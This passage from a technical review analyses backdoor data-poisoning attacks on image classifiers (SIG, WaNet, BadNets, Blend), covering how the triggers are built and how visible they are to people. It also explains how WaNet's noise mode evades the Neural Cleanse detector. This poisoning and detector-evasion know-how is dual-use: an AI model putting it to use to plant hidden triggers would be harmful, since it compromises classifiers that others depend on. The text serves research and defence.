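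SIG could be run at both poisoning rates, 5% and 10%, on FOOD-11, a set of food photographs with bread as the target class. The higher rate raised the ASR on ResNet-18 from 95% to 97%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 78.0%. With BadNets, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. FOOD-11 has about 900 training images per class on average, and 10% of the set is 987 images, so SIG probably altered nearly all the bread images at that rate. The drop in accuracy would be consistent with the network having largely stopped recognising bread without the sinusoidal signal.

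SIG fails when the attacker can alter only a few images, and only faintly. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 20 CIFAR-10 images, 0.4% of the target class, by at most 10 levels out of 255. SIG's attack success rate on ResNet-18 was 0.36%. Their trigger, which lightens and darkens alternate pixels in a checkerboard pattern, reached 95.7% under the same conditions with correct labels. On 100 ImageNet classes, with 40% of the target class altered by at most 16 levels, SIG reached 0.11% and the checkerboard trigger 83.8%.

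Yang and colleagues explain the gap by how much a pattern stands out from natural images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so their score for a pattern depends mainly on the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A checkerboard has the largest possible sum. A wave of the same amplitude with f = 6 has a sum about 13 times smaller on a 32-pixel image and more than 500 times smaller on a 224-pixel image, where wider stripes make the change between neighbouring pixels tiny. The score describes the pattern and does not prove that a network will learn it, but it suggests that part of SIG's heavy requirements come from the smooth wave and not from the clean labels alone.

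### The wave and the labels are separate choices

The formula for the wave doesn't involve labels, so an attacker can add the wave to target-class images and keep their labels, as Barni and colleagues did, or add it to images of other classes and relabel them. The second version is a dirty-label attack, closer to Blend with a striped overlay, and should be easier for a network to learn. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, notes that this choice strongly affects which countermeasures work, because checks for wrong labels can expose only the dirty-label version.

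Papers use the name SIG both for attacks that keep the original labels and for attacks that change them, and sometimes the same paper does both. Wang and colleagues kept the labels unchanged when they tested SIG on image classifiers. In one of their tests on object detectors, they added the wave to images and relabelled every object as an aeroplane. With 10% of the images poisoned, Faster R-CNN then classified 94% of the objects from other classes as aeroplanes. Because this test changed the labels, its result doesn't show whether SIG works without changing them.

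Shared code only partly solves the problem. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which supplied the baseline attacks for Wang and colleagues' classification tests, offers common implementations because differences in settings had made comparisons between attacks unfair. But a researcher who takes only the wave from such a collection can still pair it with any labels. Huang and colleagues, for example, describe SIG as a periodic signal that covers the full image, which fits either version.

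The poisoning rate sometimes shows whether a SIG experiment changed labels. A clean-label attack on one target class can poison only images in that class, which make up 10% of a training set with ten equal classes and 1% of a set with 100. A SIG result at 5% on 100 equal classes must therefore involve changed labels. Huang and colleagues used 5% on CIFAR-10, where either version is possible, and the clean-label version would alter half of the target class.

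## How does image warping serve as a trigger?

WaNet only moves the image's existing content, whereas BadNets adds a stamp, Blend a second picture and SIG a wave. The attacker picks one slight distortion as the trigger for a dirty-label attack. Nguyen and Tran chose warping because they found that people are bad at recognising small geometric changes and networks are very good at it.

WaNet uses an *elastic* warp as its trigger, which shifts different parts of the image by different amounts, as if the picture were printed on a rubber sheet and someone pulled gently at several points. Rotating, scaling or tilting the image would make a poor trigger because moving a camera can have the same effect, so a clean photo from a new angle could activate the backdoor.

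### Building the warp

The warp is a field M that holds two numbers for every pixel of the new image, a horizontal and a vertical shift. Together they give the place in the original image from which the pixel takes its value. The triggered image is

B(x) = W(x, M), with M = φ(↑(ψ(rand(k, k, 2)) × s))

Reading the formula for M from the inside out gives five steps:

1. Lay a grid of k by k control points over the image and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point. With the default k = 4, there are 16 points and 32 numbers.
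2. Divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value (ψ), so that their average size is exactly 1.
3. Multiply by the strength s, which is 0.5 by default.
4. Fill in a shift for every pixel by bicubic interpolation (↑), which fits a smooth surface to the control points.
5. Clip the field (φ), so that no pixel takes its value from outside the image. Without this step, the warp could leave suspicious black edges.

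The attacker draws M once and uses it for every image, in training and at test time.

The function W then resamples the image. A sampling point usually falls between pixels, so W takes a weighted average of the nearest four. Suppose the point lies 0.29 pixels directly to the right of a pixel with value 100, and the next pixel has value 200. The new value is 0.71 × 100 + 0.29 × 200 = 129. If both pixels had the value 100, the new value would still be 100.

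WaNet changes an image most along outlines and hardly at all in flat areas. On an MNIST digit, the black background stays black and only the borders of the strokes change. WaNet is therefore not a static trigger, even though its warping field M is the same for every image. With M fixed, each new pixel is a fixed weighted average of old pixels, so if x is the image written as a row of pixel values, the warped image is xR for some fixed matrix R. The change is x(R − I), where I is the identity matrix, so it depends on x. In a vision transformer, a patch of plain sky keeps the same initial token embedding, while a patch that contains a sharp outline gets a different one.

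### How far the pixels move

If the shifts in M are in pixels, as the paper's description suggests, s = 0.5 moves the control points by an average of half a pixel along each axis. The code for training WaNet models in *FeatureRE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), the software for another group's paper on reconstructing triggers, gives half that distance.

The difference comes from the units. PyTorch's resampling function uses coordinates that run from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other. In an image H pixels wide, the H − 1 steps from the first pixel to the last cover 2 units, so one unit is (H − 1)/2 pixels. The code divides the shifts by H before adding them to these coordinates. The average shift of a control point along one axis is then

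(s/H) × (H − 1)/2 = s(H − 1)/(2H)

For s = 0.5 and H = 32, the average shift is 0.24 pixels. The random numbers are uniform, so the largest shifts are about twice the average, and no control point moves much more than half a pixel along either axis. Pixels between the control points tend to move a little less, because interpolation mixes shifts that may point in opposite directions.

The amount of bending also depends on the distance between control points. In a 32-pixel image with k = 4, neighbouring points are about 10 pixels apart. Their shifts along an axis differ by about a third of a pixel on average, so the warp typically stretches or squeezes the image between them by about 3%.

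H almost cancels out of the formula, so the same settings also move the control points of a 224-pixel image by about a quarter of a pixel. Relative to image size, this shift is one seventh of that in a 32-pixel image. For a vision transformer with 224-pixel inputs, the trigger's strength therefore depends on whether the researcher warps a CIFAR-10 image before or after enlarging it. The average shift in the enlarged image is 1.7 pixels if the warp comes first, but 0.25 pixels if it comes afterwards. In the second case, the control points are 74 pixels apart, so the typical stretch is only about 0.4%. Two papers can report WaNet with k = 4 and s = 0.5 even though their triggers differ greatly in strength.

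Adding control points is one way to adjust the warp for larger images. *DIAGNOSIS* (2023), a method for detecting whether someone trained a text-to-image model on protected images, uses the WaNet warp as its default signal and sets k to a tenth of the image height. This keeps the control points roughly 10 pixels apart at any image size, but it does not lengthen the shifts.

### Neural Cleanse and the need for noise mode

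When Nguyen and Tran trained networks in the usual way, clean accuracy and ASR were both high, but Neural Cleanse exposed the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse needs only the finished model and some clean images. For each class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern k (here a picture, not the grid size) that together turn any image into class t. Huang and colleagues give its objective, which in the notation used for BadNets and Blend is to minimise

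L(f((1 − m)·x + m·k), t) + λ Σm

The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the model assigns the altered images to class t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which increases with the size of the mask, and λ balances the two terms. The pattern has to overwrite much of the image for an ordinary class, but a mask about the size of the stamp should be enough for the target class of a BadNets model. Neural Cleanse compares the mask sizes of all the classes and computes an anomaly index, which is how far one class's mask size lies from the median relative to the usual spread. Nguyen and Tran used the standard threshold, which counts a model as backdoored if its index is above 2.

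A warp changes each image differently, so no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it. Neural Cleanse can still detect WaNet if the model had no special training. For the target class "airplane" on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran found that the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered from such a model was a few scattered points, far smaller than the large, roughly aeroplane-shaped pattern it recovered from a clean model. They concluded that the network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warp rather than the warp itself, and that a small fixed pattern could imitate those artefacts.

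The WaNet paper does not identify the artefacts. Slight blurring is a plausible candidate, because resampling averages neighbouring pixels under almost any warp. In ordinary backdoor training, only images with the target label have been resampled, so any trace of resampling predicts the target class as well as the warp does.

*Noise mode* removes this shortcut by adding resampled images that keep their true labels. Each training image falls at random into one of three modes:

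| Mode | Share of images | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | x | True class |
| Attack | 10% | W(x, M) | Target class |
| Noise | 20% | W(x, M + N) | True class |

N is a set of random shifts, drawn anew for each image and separately for each pixel. (The paper's text describes the noise as Gaussian, but its formula and the FeatureRE code use uniform noise.) In the code, N has about the same range as M, up to half a pixel along each axis. The main difference is that M varies smoothly across the image, while N changes abruptly from one pixel to the next.

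Resampling artefacts now appear twice as often with a true label as with the target label, so they no longer indicate the target class. To fit the labels, the network has to distinguish M from M + N.

Noise mode worked against Neural Cleanse. The anomaly index stayed below 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was lower than for the clean models. The pattern for "airplane" again looked much like the clean model's. Nguyen and Tran saw the same contrast on MNIST and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and with a second target class. They left out the patterns for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, because even the clean model's patterns were too small and sparse to interpret. The ablation is convincing because noise mode hardly affected clean accuracy or ASR, so no one could have told from those two figures alone which kind of backdoor the network had learned.

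Nguyen and Tran go further and say that noise mode makes the network respond only to the chosen warp. Their evidence is that it still classifies images correctly under random warps. In the FeatureRE code, however, those test images use M + N, the same rough perturbation as in training, so a network that responded to any smooth warp but ignored rough ones would also pass. A better test would apply a different smooth warp, drawn with the same k and s, and count how often the network predicted the target class, but Nguyen and Tran do not report one.

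### Results on convolutional networks

The researchers trained a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and a standard ResNet-18 on CelebA. For CelebA, they combined three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, smiling, and mouth slightly open) into eight classes. Every run used k = 4, s = 0.5 and the shares in the table above.

| Dataset | Image size | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under perturbed warps |
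|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | 32 × 32 | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 64 × 64 | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

An average shift of about a quarter of a pixel was thus enough for an ASR near 99% or higher on every dataset. Perturbing the warp lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, as the last column shows. Nguyen and Tran say the networks performed like benign models on clean images, but their table does not list benign models' accuracy for comparison.

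WaNet also worked as an all-to-all attack, like the one in BadNets. The ASR was 98.3% on GTSRB, 95.9% on MNIST, 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 78.6% on CelebA. An all-to-all attack also depends on recognising the true class, and accuracy on clean CelebA images was only 78.7%, so the warp probably has little to do with the low ASR on that dataset.

Because the warp is random, one good result could be luck. Nguyen and Tran checked this by drawing eight warps and training a CIFAR-10 network on each. Clean accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a spread of 0.08 points, and ASR averaged 99.40%, with a spread of 0.21 points. An attacker can apparently use almost any random warp at these settings.

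The settings themselves matter more. When Nguyen and Tran lowered k or s on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell while clean accuracy stayed steady. They suggest that a very weak warp leaves the poisoned images nearly identical to clean ones, so they act like a minority of mislabelled images and the network doesn't learn from them. As k or s rose, the ASR rose too, then levelled off near 100%. An attacker can only raise k and s so far before the warp becomes visible. In the paper's examples, the warp is almost invisible when k is below 6 and s is below 0.75, and people in its inspection study found WaNet much harder to spot than the other triggers.

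Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean photos correctly and assigned 96% of the warped ones to the target class. With only 50 warped images, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The small shifts can survive the camera because enlarging an image on a screen enlarges them too. However, the researchers had warped the images digitally before displaying them, and an attacker has no way to bend a real scene by a fraction of a pixel that is as simple as wearing sunglasses in front of a camera.

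### When the attacker can only supply data

Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls training, so the attacker can change which images are poisoned on each pass through the data, as well as add noise mode. The FeatureRE code does this by warping the first tenth of every batch and reshuffling the batches on each pass. After 100 passes, the chance that a given image has never been warped is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The network therefore trains on nearly every image both unwarped with its true label and warped with the target label. Because the two versions show the same object, the warp is much easier to isolate.

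An attacker who can only contribute data has to choose the poisoned images once. The attacker could still imitate noise mode by including images with perturbed warps and correct labels, but at the paper's rates this would mean altering 30% of the training set.

Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used WaNet's trigger without interfering in training. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and trained several convolutional networks on it. They found that the original settings were "not strong enough to generate effective triggers", so they increased the grid from 4 by 4 to 32 by 32. They do not give the default warp's ASR with this remark. They also used half the original poisoning rate and no data augmentation (random cropping, rotation and flipping of the training images), so the loss of control over training may not be the only reason the warp failed.

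With the larger grid, every pixel in a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image has its own control point, so no interpolation is needed. If s stayed at 0.5, pixels would move about as far as before, but the shifts of neighbouring control points would differ by a third of a pixel over one pixel instead of ten. This would raise the typical stretch from about 3% to about 32%. The trigger would then be a fixed version of the rough, pixel-by-pixel noise that Nguyen and Tran's networks learned to ignore.

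Without noise mode, a network can rely on artefacts here too. Huang and colleagues' tests of reduced triggers fit this explanation, since training on only WaNet's scattered pixels gave a slightly higher ASR than training on the whole warp.

Unlike Huang and colleagues, BackdoorBench assumes that a WaNet attacker controls training. Its *attack.Wanet* code applies the warp while the model trains and sets the poisoning rate per batch, with a separate setting for the share of noise images. The assumption applies even when its WaNet results are compared with BadNets or Blend attacks that need only a poisoned dataset.

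## How easily can a person see each trigger?

People find WaNet much harder to see than the other three triggers. The main evidence is a study by Nguyen and Tran, who picked 25 random images from GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, and made a triggered copy of each with every method. They taught participants how the attack works and what to look for. For each method, 40 people then judged whether each of the 25 originals and 25 copies was genuine, giving 2,000 answers.

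The table shows the fooling rates. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Trigger | Triggered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets type) | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The clean images matter because a viewer could catch every trigger by calling every image fake. With WaNet, people flagged 61.4% of the warped images and 17.4% of the clean ones. Guessing would have made these rates about equal, so people could often tell warped images from clean ones. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% of warped images that people missed as not far from the 50% expected from random selection, but that comparison leaves out how seldom people flagged clean images.

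False alarms also affect how useful a review is. If 10% of the images in a dataset carried a SIG trigger, and a reviewer did as well as the people in this study, about 81% of the images the reviewer flagged would carry the trigger. With WaNet, only 28% would, and the reviewer would still miss more than a third of the warped images.

### Why an overlay can be easier to spot than a stamp

A faint overlay fooled fewer people than an opaque stamp because the stamp changes only a few pixels, and in the corner of a small, blurry photo it can pass for part of the background. The overlay covers the whole image, including the flat, evenly coloured face of the sign, where there is no texture to hide it. Someone who knows what to look for can therefore search for it anywhere in the image.

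The gap between Blend and the stamp is also small. For each method, people gave 1,000 answers on 25 triggered images, 40 per image, and made 14 errors with Blend and 87 with the stamp. Two or three signs where the stamp was hard to see could explain the difference. WaNet's 386 errors must come from at least ten images, so its lead is much more reliable.

The ranking of BadNets, Blend and SIG also depends on their settings, and Nguyen and Tran do not state the blend ratio or SIG amplitude they used. An attacker can lower both, and halving either one halves the change to every pixel. A stronger warp would reduce WaNet's lead, so we can infer little from its 38.6% fooling rate about the 32-by-32 grid that Huang and colleagues used.

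Road signs probably made WaNet's warp easier to see. Of the warped images that people caught most often, one showed a round sign that was not quite round, and another showed a sign with a slightly curved edge. People know what shape a road sign should be, but few would notice the same bend in a picture of a frog.

### Later studies

Researchers with rival triggers, who unlike Nguyen and Tran had no interest in WaNet doing well, found much the same. *BppAttack* (2022) repeated the study design with 40 people and GTSRB images, and WaNet again fooled people more often than earlier triggers. Wang and colleagues tested 40 people who had received instructions about the attacks, using larger images (224 pixels wide), with 10 clean and 10 triggered images per method. WaNet's fooling rate was 42.3% on triggered images and 28.5% on clean ones, compared with 2.0% and 1.8% for Blend and 1.0% and 1.3%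 for SIG. They did not test BadNets, and their SIG attack used twice the amplitude that Barni and colleagues had used on road signs.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the largest study, *Hide and Seek*, and had no trigger of their own to promote. They applied 20 attacks to images from six datasets and collected about 30,000 judgements from computer science students at three institutions. The students judged only whether an image looked suspicious or, when the original was beside it, whether the two looked identical.

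| What the viewer could compare the image with | WaNet images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| Three clean images from the same dataset | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 32.6% | 23.7% |

These viewers flagged warped images only slightly more often than clean ones when they couldn't see the original. The trained viewers in the WaNet study did much better, which suggests that knowing about warps helps a lot, though the two studies also used different images. The rates for clean images are averages over all six datasets, and they varied widely between datasets. Viewers wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photos, but 48.8% of clean MNIST-M images (digits on coloured backgrounds) when they had no other image for comparison.

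Patch triggers were easy to see in all three conditions. The five that Liu and colleagues tested, including a 4-by-4 BadNets stamp, had average detection rates of about 90%. The study also tested Blend, using the Hello Kitty picture, and the ramp signal from Barni and colleagues, but not the sine wave.

A fooling rate near 50% can mean that a trigger is invisible or that the viewers were careless. Liu and colleagues dropped a version of their study that used paid crowd workers, because the workers called about half of all pairs different, whether the two images were identical or completely unlike. Nguyen and Tran's participants were clearly paying attention, since they caught nearly every Blend and SIG image.

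The score expected from guessing also depends on the task. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), people had to pick out the one poisoned image among five, so guessing would give a fooling rate of 80%.

### What image-similarity metrics miss

Human studies are slow, so many papers report a similarity score between the clean and the triggered image instead. Three are common:

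- *PSNR* depends on the mean squared difference between pixels, MSE. It equals 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change.
- *SSIM* compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1.
- *LPIPS* passes both images through a pretrained network and measures how far apart their internal features are. Identical images score 0.

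The table compares values from Liu and colleagues, averaged over six datasets, with values measured on CIFAR-10 in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026).

| Trigger | PSNR, 2022 | SSIM, 2022 | LPIPS, 2022 | PSNR, 2026 | SSIM, 2026 | LPIPS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.2 | 0.953 | 0.034 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.004 |
| Blend | 19.8 | 0.898 | 0.007 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.048 |
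| Ramp signal | 25.6 | 0.873 | 0.021 | – | – | – |
| WaNet | 33.6 | 0.983 | 0.003 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.004 |

WaNet is the least visible trigger, or tied for least visible, in every column, as it is in tests with people. The other triggers are harder to rank. Blend scores much better than BadNets on LPIPS in one study and much worse in the other.

*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) gives SIG's sine wave a PSNR of 25.1 on CIFAR-10, against 22.5 for Blend. The mean squared change is 200, as expected for a sine wave of amplitude Δ = 20, whose mean square is Δ²/2. SIG also scored better than Blend on SSIM and LPIPS, and on GTSRB and ImageNet. But SIG had a lower overall fooling rate than Blend in both human studies that tested the two. People may recognise regular stripes easily even when each pixel changes little.

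PSNR doesn't depend on where the change is. A 3-by-3 stamp that changes nine pixels of a 32-pixel image by 200 levels has the same PSNR as a change of about 19 levels at every pixel, though the two look nothing alike. PSNR is also a poor measure of how visible movement is. Shifting a whole photo sideways by one pixel adds error at every edge, which lowers PSNR, but the photo looks the same. A warp that makes a round sign slightly oval may lower PSNR less and still be noticeable.

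SSIM gives stamped images high scores because most of its windows contain no part of the stamp. *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (2024) reports an SSIM of 99.9% for BadNets, 91.6% for Blend and 91.7% for WaNet on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. People would probably find WaNet harder to see than Blend, despite their similar scores. A warp that moves fine texture, such as grass or fur, can lower the score even though nobody would notice the change.

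LPIPS can be less sensitive to small movements because it compares features rather than pixels, but it has no rule that road signs should be round. All three metrics compare an image with its original, so none of them measures whether the image looks odd on its own.

Across all the attacks in Liu and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between PSNR and the detection rate was −0.82 when viewers had the original beside the triggered image. It weakened to −0.59 when they had other clean images and to −0.48 when they had no clean images. For LPIPS, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.59.

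Similarity scores can still help match triggers for strength. To match WaNet's PSNR of 31.5 dB in the CIFAR-10 measurements, SIG would need an amplitude of about 10. Blend would need an α of about 0.06, if the measured version used 0.2, as its largest pixel changes suggest. A human study at those settings would compare the triggers more fairly, although equal PSNR would not make them equally visible.

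Scores from different papers are not safe to combine. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) lists WaNet at about 15 dB on images of house numbers. That score means a mean squared difference roughly 40 times as large as a score of 31.5 dB does, although both attacks are called WaNet.

### Reviewing training data and watching inputs

People in these studies judged images without seeing their labels. WaNet's fooling rate therefore overstates how often its poisoned images would go unnoticed in a review of the training data, where wrong labels can reveal them. Clean-label SIG keeps every label correct, but its stripes appear on a large share of one class, so a reviewer scrolling through that class would see them repeatedly.

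The trigger may also be fainter in the training images than in the test images, as in the Blend experiments by Chen and colleagues. Making it ten times fainter raises PSNR by 20 dB. For Adaptive-Blend, which trains on only part of the overlay, Tajalli and colleagues measured 26.4 dB for the training images and 20.9 dB for the test images on CIFAR-10. A visibility figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes training or test images.

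Checking every image by eye also takes a long time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, viewers typically took 66 seconds to judge 20 images when they had a few clean ones for reference. At that pace, checking CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 46 hours, and a 12.5% false-alarm rate would leave about 6,000 clean images to check again. Checking a sample is quicker but can miss a small attack. If 115 of 600,000 images carry a trigger, as in one of the Blend experiments, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 17% chance of including at least one.

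At test time, a person sees the trigger at full strength but has no original to compare it with, as Wang and colleagues point out. The model's output may be a better clue than the image. If the model classifies an obvious stop sign as a speed limit sign, an observer has reason to be suspicious even if the image looks perfect.

### Where the architecture comes in

A triggered image has the same pixels whether a vision transformer or a convolutional network classifies it, so the human results above apply to both. Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG16 and ViT-Small but did not repeat their image-similarity measurements for each network, because the scores depend mostly on the trigger.

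Architecture can indirectly affect how visible a trigger is, because researchers often enlarge small images for a vision transformer. A 3-by-3-pixel stamp covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image if the attacker adds it before enlargement, but only 0.02% if it is added afterwards. A default WaNet warp is also much weaker, relative to the picture, when applied after enlargement. SIG with f = 6 has six cycles across the image in both cases.

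Liu and colleagues found that small stamps, Blend and WaNet were all harder to see in ImageNet photos than in smaller images. They attribute the result for Blend and WaNet to weaker changes per pixel. That makes sense for WaNet, which warps the image, but α sets Blend's strength regardless of image size, so the busier content of ImageNet photos is a more likely reason for Blend.

A network may also need a stronger trigger before it learns the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues reported an ASR of 98.5% for WaNet on ResNet-18 but only 22.1% on ViT-Small. An attacker could try to raise the ASR on ViT-Small by strengthening the warp, which would make it easier to see, or by poisoning more images or changing the training. *IU* (2026) found the same tradeoff between visibility and ASR with a different trigger, whose ASR fell as the researchers required a higher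 PSNR.

*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) notes that most attacks designed for vision transformers use visible triggers. But an attack on a transformer does not always need a visible trigger. *Megatron* (2024) describes a clean-label trigger made for vision transformers and a test in which people were shown each poisoned image beside its clean version. For about half of the pairs, fewer than 48% of the answers picked out the poisoned image, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

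These human studies don't establish whether attacks on transformers have to be more visible, because none of them adjusted each trigger until both kinds of network reached the same ASR and then showed people the resulting images.

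## Are vision transformers easier to backdoor than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers are not generally easier to backdoor than convolutional networks. A patch trigger often works slightly better on a vision transformer, but a very faint Blend overlay can work much worse. Results for WaNet are mixed, and none of the comparisons below tested SIG on both kinds of network.

Three papers compare backdoor attacks on vision transformers and convolutional networks. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on poisoned versions of three datasets. *You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gave pretrained ImageNet models one more round of training on a poisoned ImageNet. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues,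 2024) poisoned far fewer images and retrained only the last layer of each network.

| | Doan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Subramanya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, TinyImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Transformers | ViT, DeiT | DeiT-T, DeiT-S | ViT-Base, CaiT |
| Convolutional networks | VGG11, ResNet-18, BiT | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 |
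| Training on poisoned data | Fine-tuning after ImageNet-21k pretraining | Fine-tuning for one epoch | Last layer only, 10 epochs |
| Poisoning rate (whole set) | Under 10% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Triggers | BadNets, WaNet | White squares, Hello Kitty overlay | BadNets, WaNet, a hidden patch trigger |

TinyImageNet has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of large ResNets. DeiT-T and DeiT-S are the tiny and small versions of DeiT, and CaiT is a related, deeper model.

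### A small advantage for patch triggers

Doan and colleagues obtained these results on TinyImageNet:

| Network | BadNets ASR | BadNets clean accuracy | WaNet ASR | WaNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.02% | 86.46% | 99.99% | 77.48% |
| DeiT | 95.77% | 87.76% | 98.53% | 83.90% |
| BiT | 96.94% | 80.99% | 99.99% | 75.90% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.16% | 68.67% | 99.98% | 68.23% |
| VGG11 | 88.57% | 61.94% | 99.21% | 64.96% |

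With BadNets, ViT had the highest ASR on all three datasets, but it beat the best convolutional network by only 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points. DeiT also beat the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but trailed BiT and ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. The gap between the best and worst convolutional networks on TinyImageNet, BiT and VGG11, was 8 points, far larger than ViT's lead over BiT. Doan and colleagues concluded that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks and perhaps slightly more so to patch triggers. Each network has only one ASR figure, and another training run might move it by a point, so the results support little more than that conclusion.

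Yuan and colleagues found a larger gap, but it depended on where they placed the trigger, a white square of 16 by 16 pixels, the size of one token. The square covered exactly one token when it was in the top left corner, and a quarter of each of four tokens when they moved it 8 pixels right and 8 down. The table gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets, for both positions and for the Hello Kitty overlay at two blend ratios.

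| Network | Clean accuracy before the attack | Square on one token | Square across four tokens | Overlay, training α = 0.02 | Overlay, training α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.1% | 91.5% (67.9%) | 92.4% (68.4%) | 94.8% (58.7%) | 99.2% (66.3%) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 94.1% (73.2%) | 94.6% (73.3%) | 94.7% (69.2%) | 99.9% (72.8%) |
| DeiT-T | 72.0% | 96.3% (70.8%) | 91.1% (67.6%) | 21.2% (71.4%) | 91.5% (71.8%) |
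| DeiT-S | 79.7% | 96.3% (79.2%) | 94.0% (78.3%) | 21.6% (78.9%) | 94.8% (79.3%) |

When the square covered one token, both DeiT models had a higher ASR than both ResNets. When it straddled four tokens, DeiT-T dropped below both ResNets and DeiT-S fell between them, while the ResNets hardly changed. The square had the same size and colour in both cases, so the transformers' greater vulnerability came largely from its alignment with the token grid. A larger square of 32 by 32 pixels, which covered four whole tokens, raised the ASR to 97.5% on DeiT-T and 98.8% on DeiT-S, compared with 93.5% and 95.7% on the ResNets.

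An attacker who knows how the victim resizes and crops images can align the stamp. Without that knowledge, or when the trigger is a sticker in front of a camera, alignment depends on chance.

### Altered versions of a stamp

Vision transformers also tolerate changes to a stamp better than convolutional networks do. In *One Pixel is All I Need*, Deng and Zhou (2024) planted backdoors with a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner, then altered the square at test time. They call an altered square that still activates the backdoor a *quasi-trigger*.

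They first moved the square to every possible position. On the ViTs, the backdoor often responded when the square was at the same offset within a different token. The convolutional networks had a lower ASR for moved squares and showed no such pattern. The ViT pattern probably arises partly because the linear embedding uses the same weights for every token, so a white square at the same offset contributes the same vector in any of them. But a convolutional network also uses the same filters everywhere, so shared weights alone do not explain why it tolerated movement less.

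They also left the square in place and tried every pixel value from 0 to 255. At every value, the ASR was higher on the ViTs than on the convolutional networks, and even a black square often activated a backdoor trained with a white one. Deng and Zhou suggest that ViTs respond to the contrast between the square and its surroundings. In a convolutional network, overlapping filters would smooth away some of that contrast.

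Some quasi-triggers worked on images where the original trigger failed. Many clean photos contain white areas near the corner and keep their true labels, so the network may learn to ignore the white square in such surroundings. Changing the square's colour or adding a border avoids this problem. An ASR measured with the original trigger can therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by adapting the trigger to each image.

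The trigger's position within a token also mattered. In ten tests on different tokens, a white square always had a higher ASR at the centre of a token than at the edge. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that their square was less effective on DeiT when they split it across four tokens. With full access to a ViT, Deng and Zhou could often activate the backdoor by changing one well-chosen pixel, although some images needed several.

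### Blend needs a stronger overlay

Yuan and colleagues blended the Hello Kitty overlay into training images at a ratio of 0.02 and measured an ASR of about 95% on the ResNets and 21% on the DeiT models. This is the largest gap between architectures in their table, and they concluded that transformers resist blended triggers better. But when they doubled the training ratio to 0.04, the ASR on the DeiT models rose to between 91% and 95%. The test ratio was 0.2 in both cases. Even at a training ratio of 0.04, the overlay changes a pixel by at most 10 levels out of 255, so a small increase in strength removed most of the transformers' resistance.

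The attack on the ResNets was also less successful than its ASR suggests. At the ratio of 0.02, clean accuracy fell by 10 points on ResNet-18 and by 7 on ResNet-50. Anyone who compared the poisoned ResNet-18 with the published model would notice the loss. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point on either DeiT model, but neither had learned the backdoor.

The short training may explain part of the gap. At a poisoning rate of 10%, one epoch on ImageNet includes about 130,000 triggered images, which is plenty of examples. However, Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, which changes the weights only slightly at each step. Their result shows that DeiT learned a faint overlay more slowly than ResNet did, but DeiT might have learned it too if training had lasted ten epochs.

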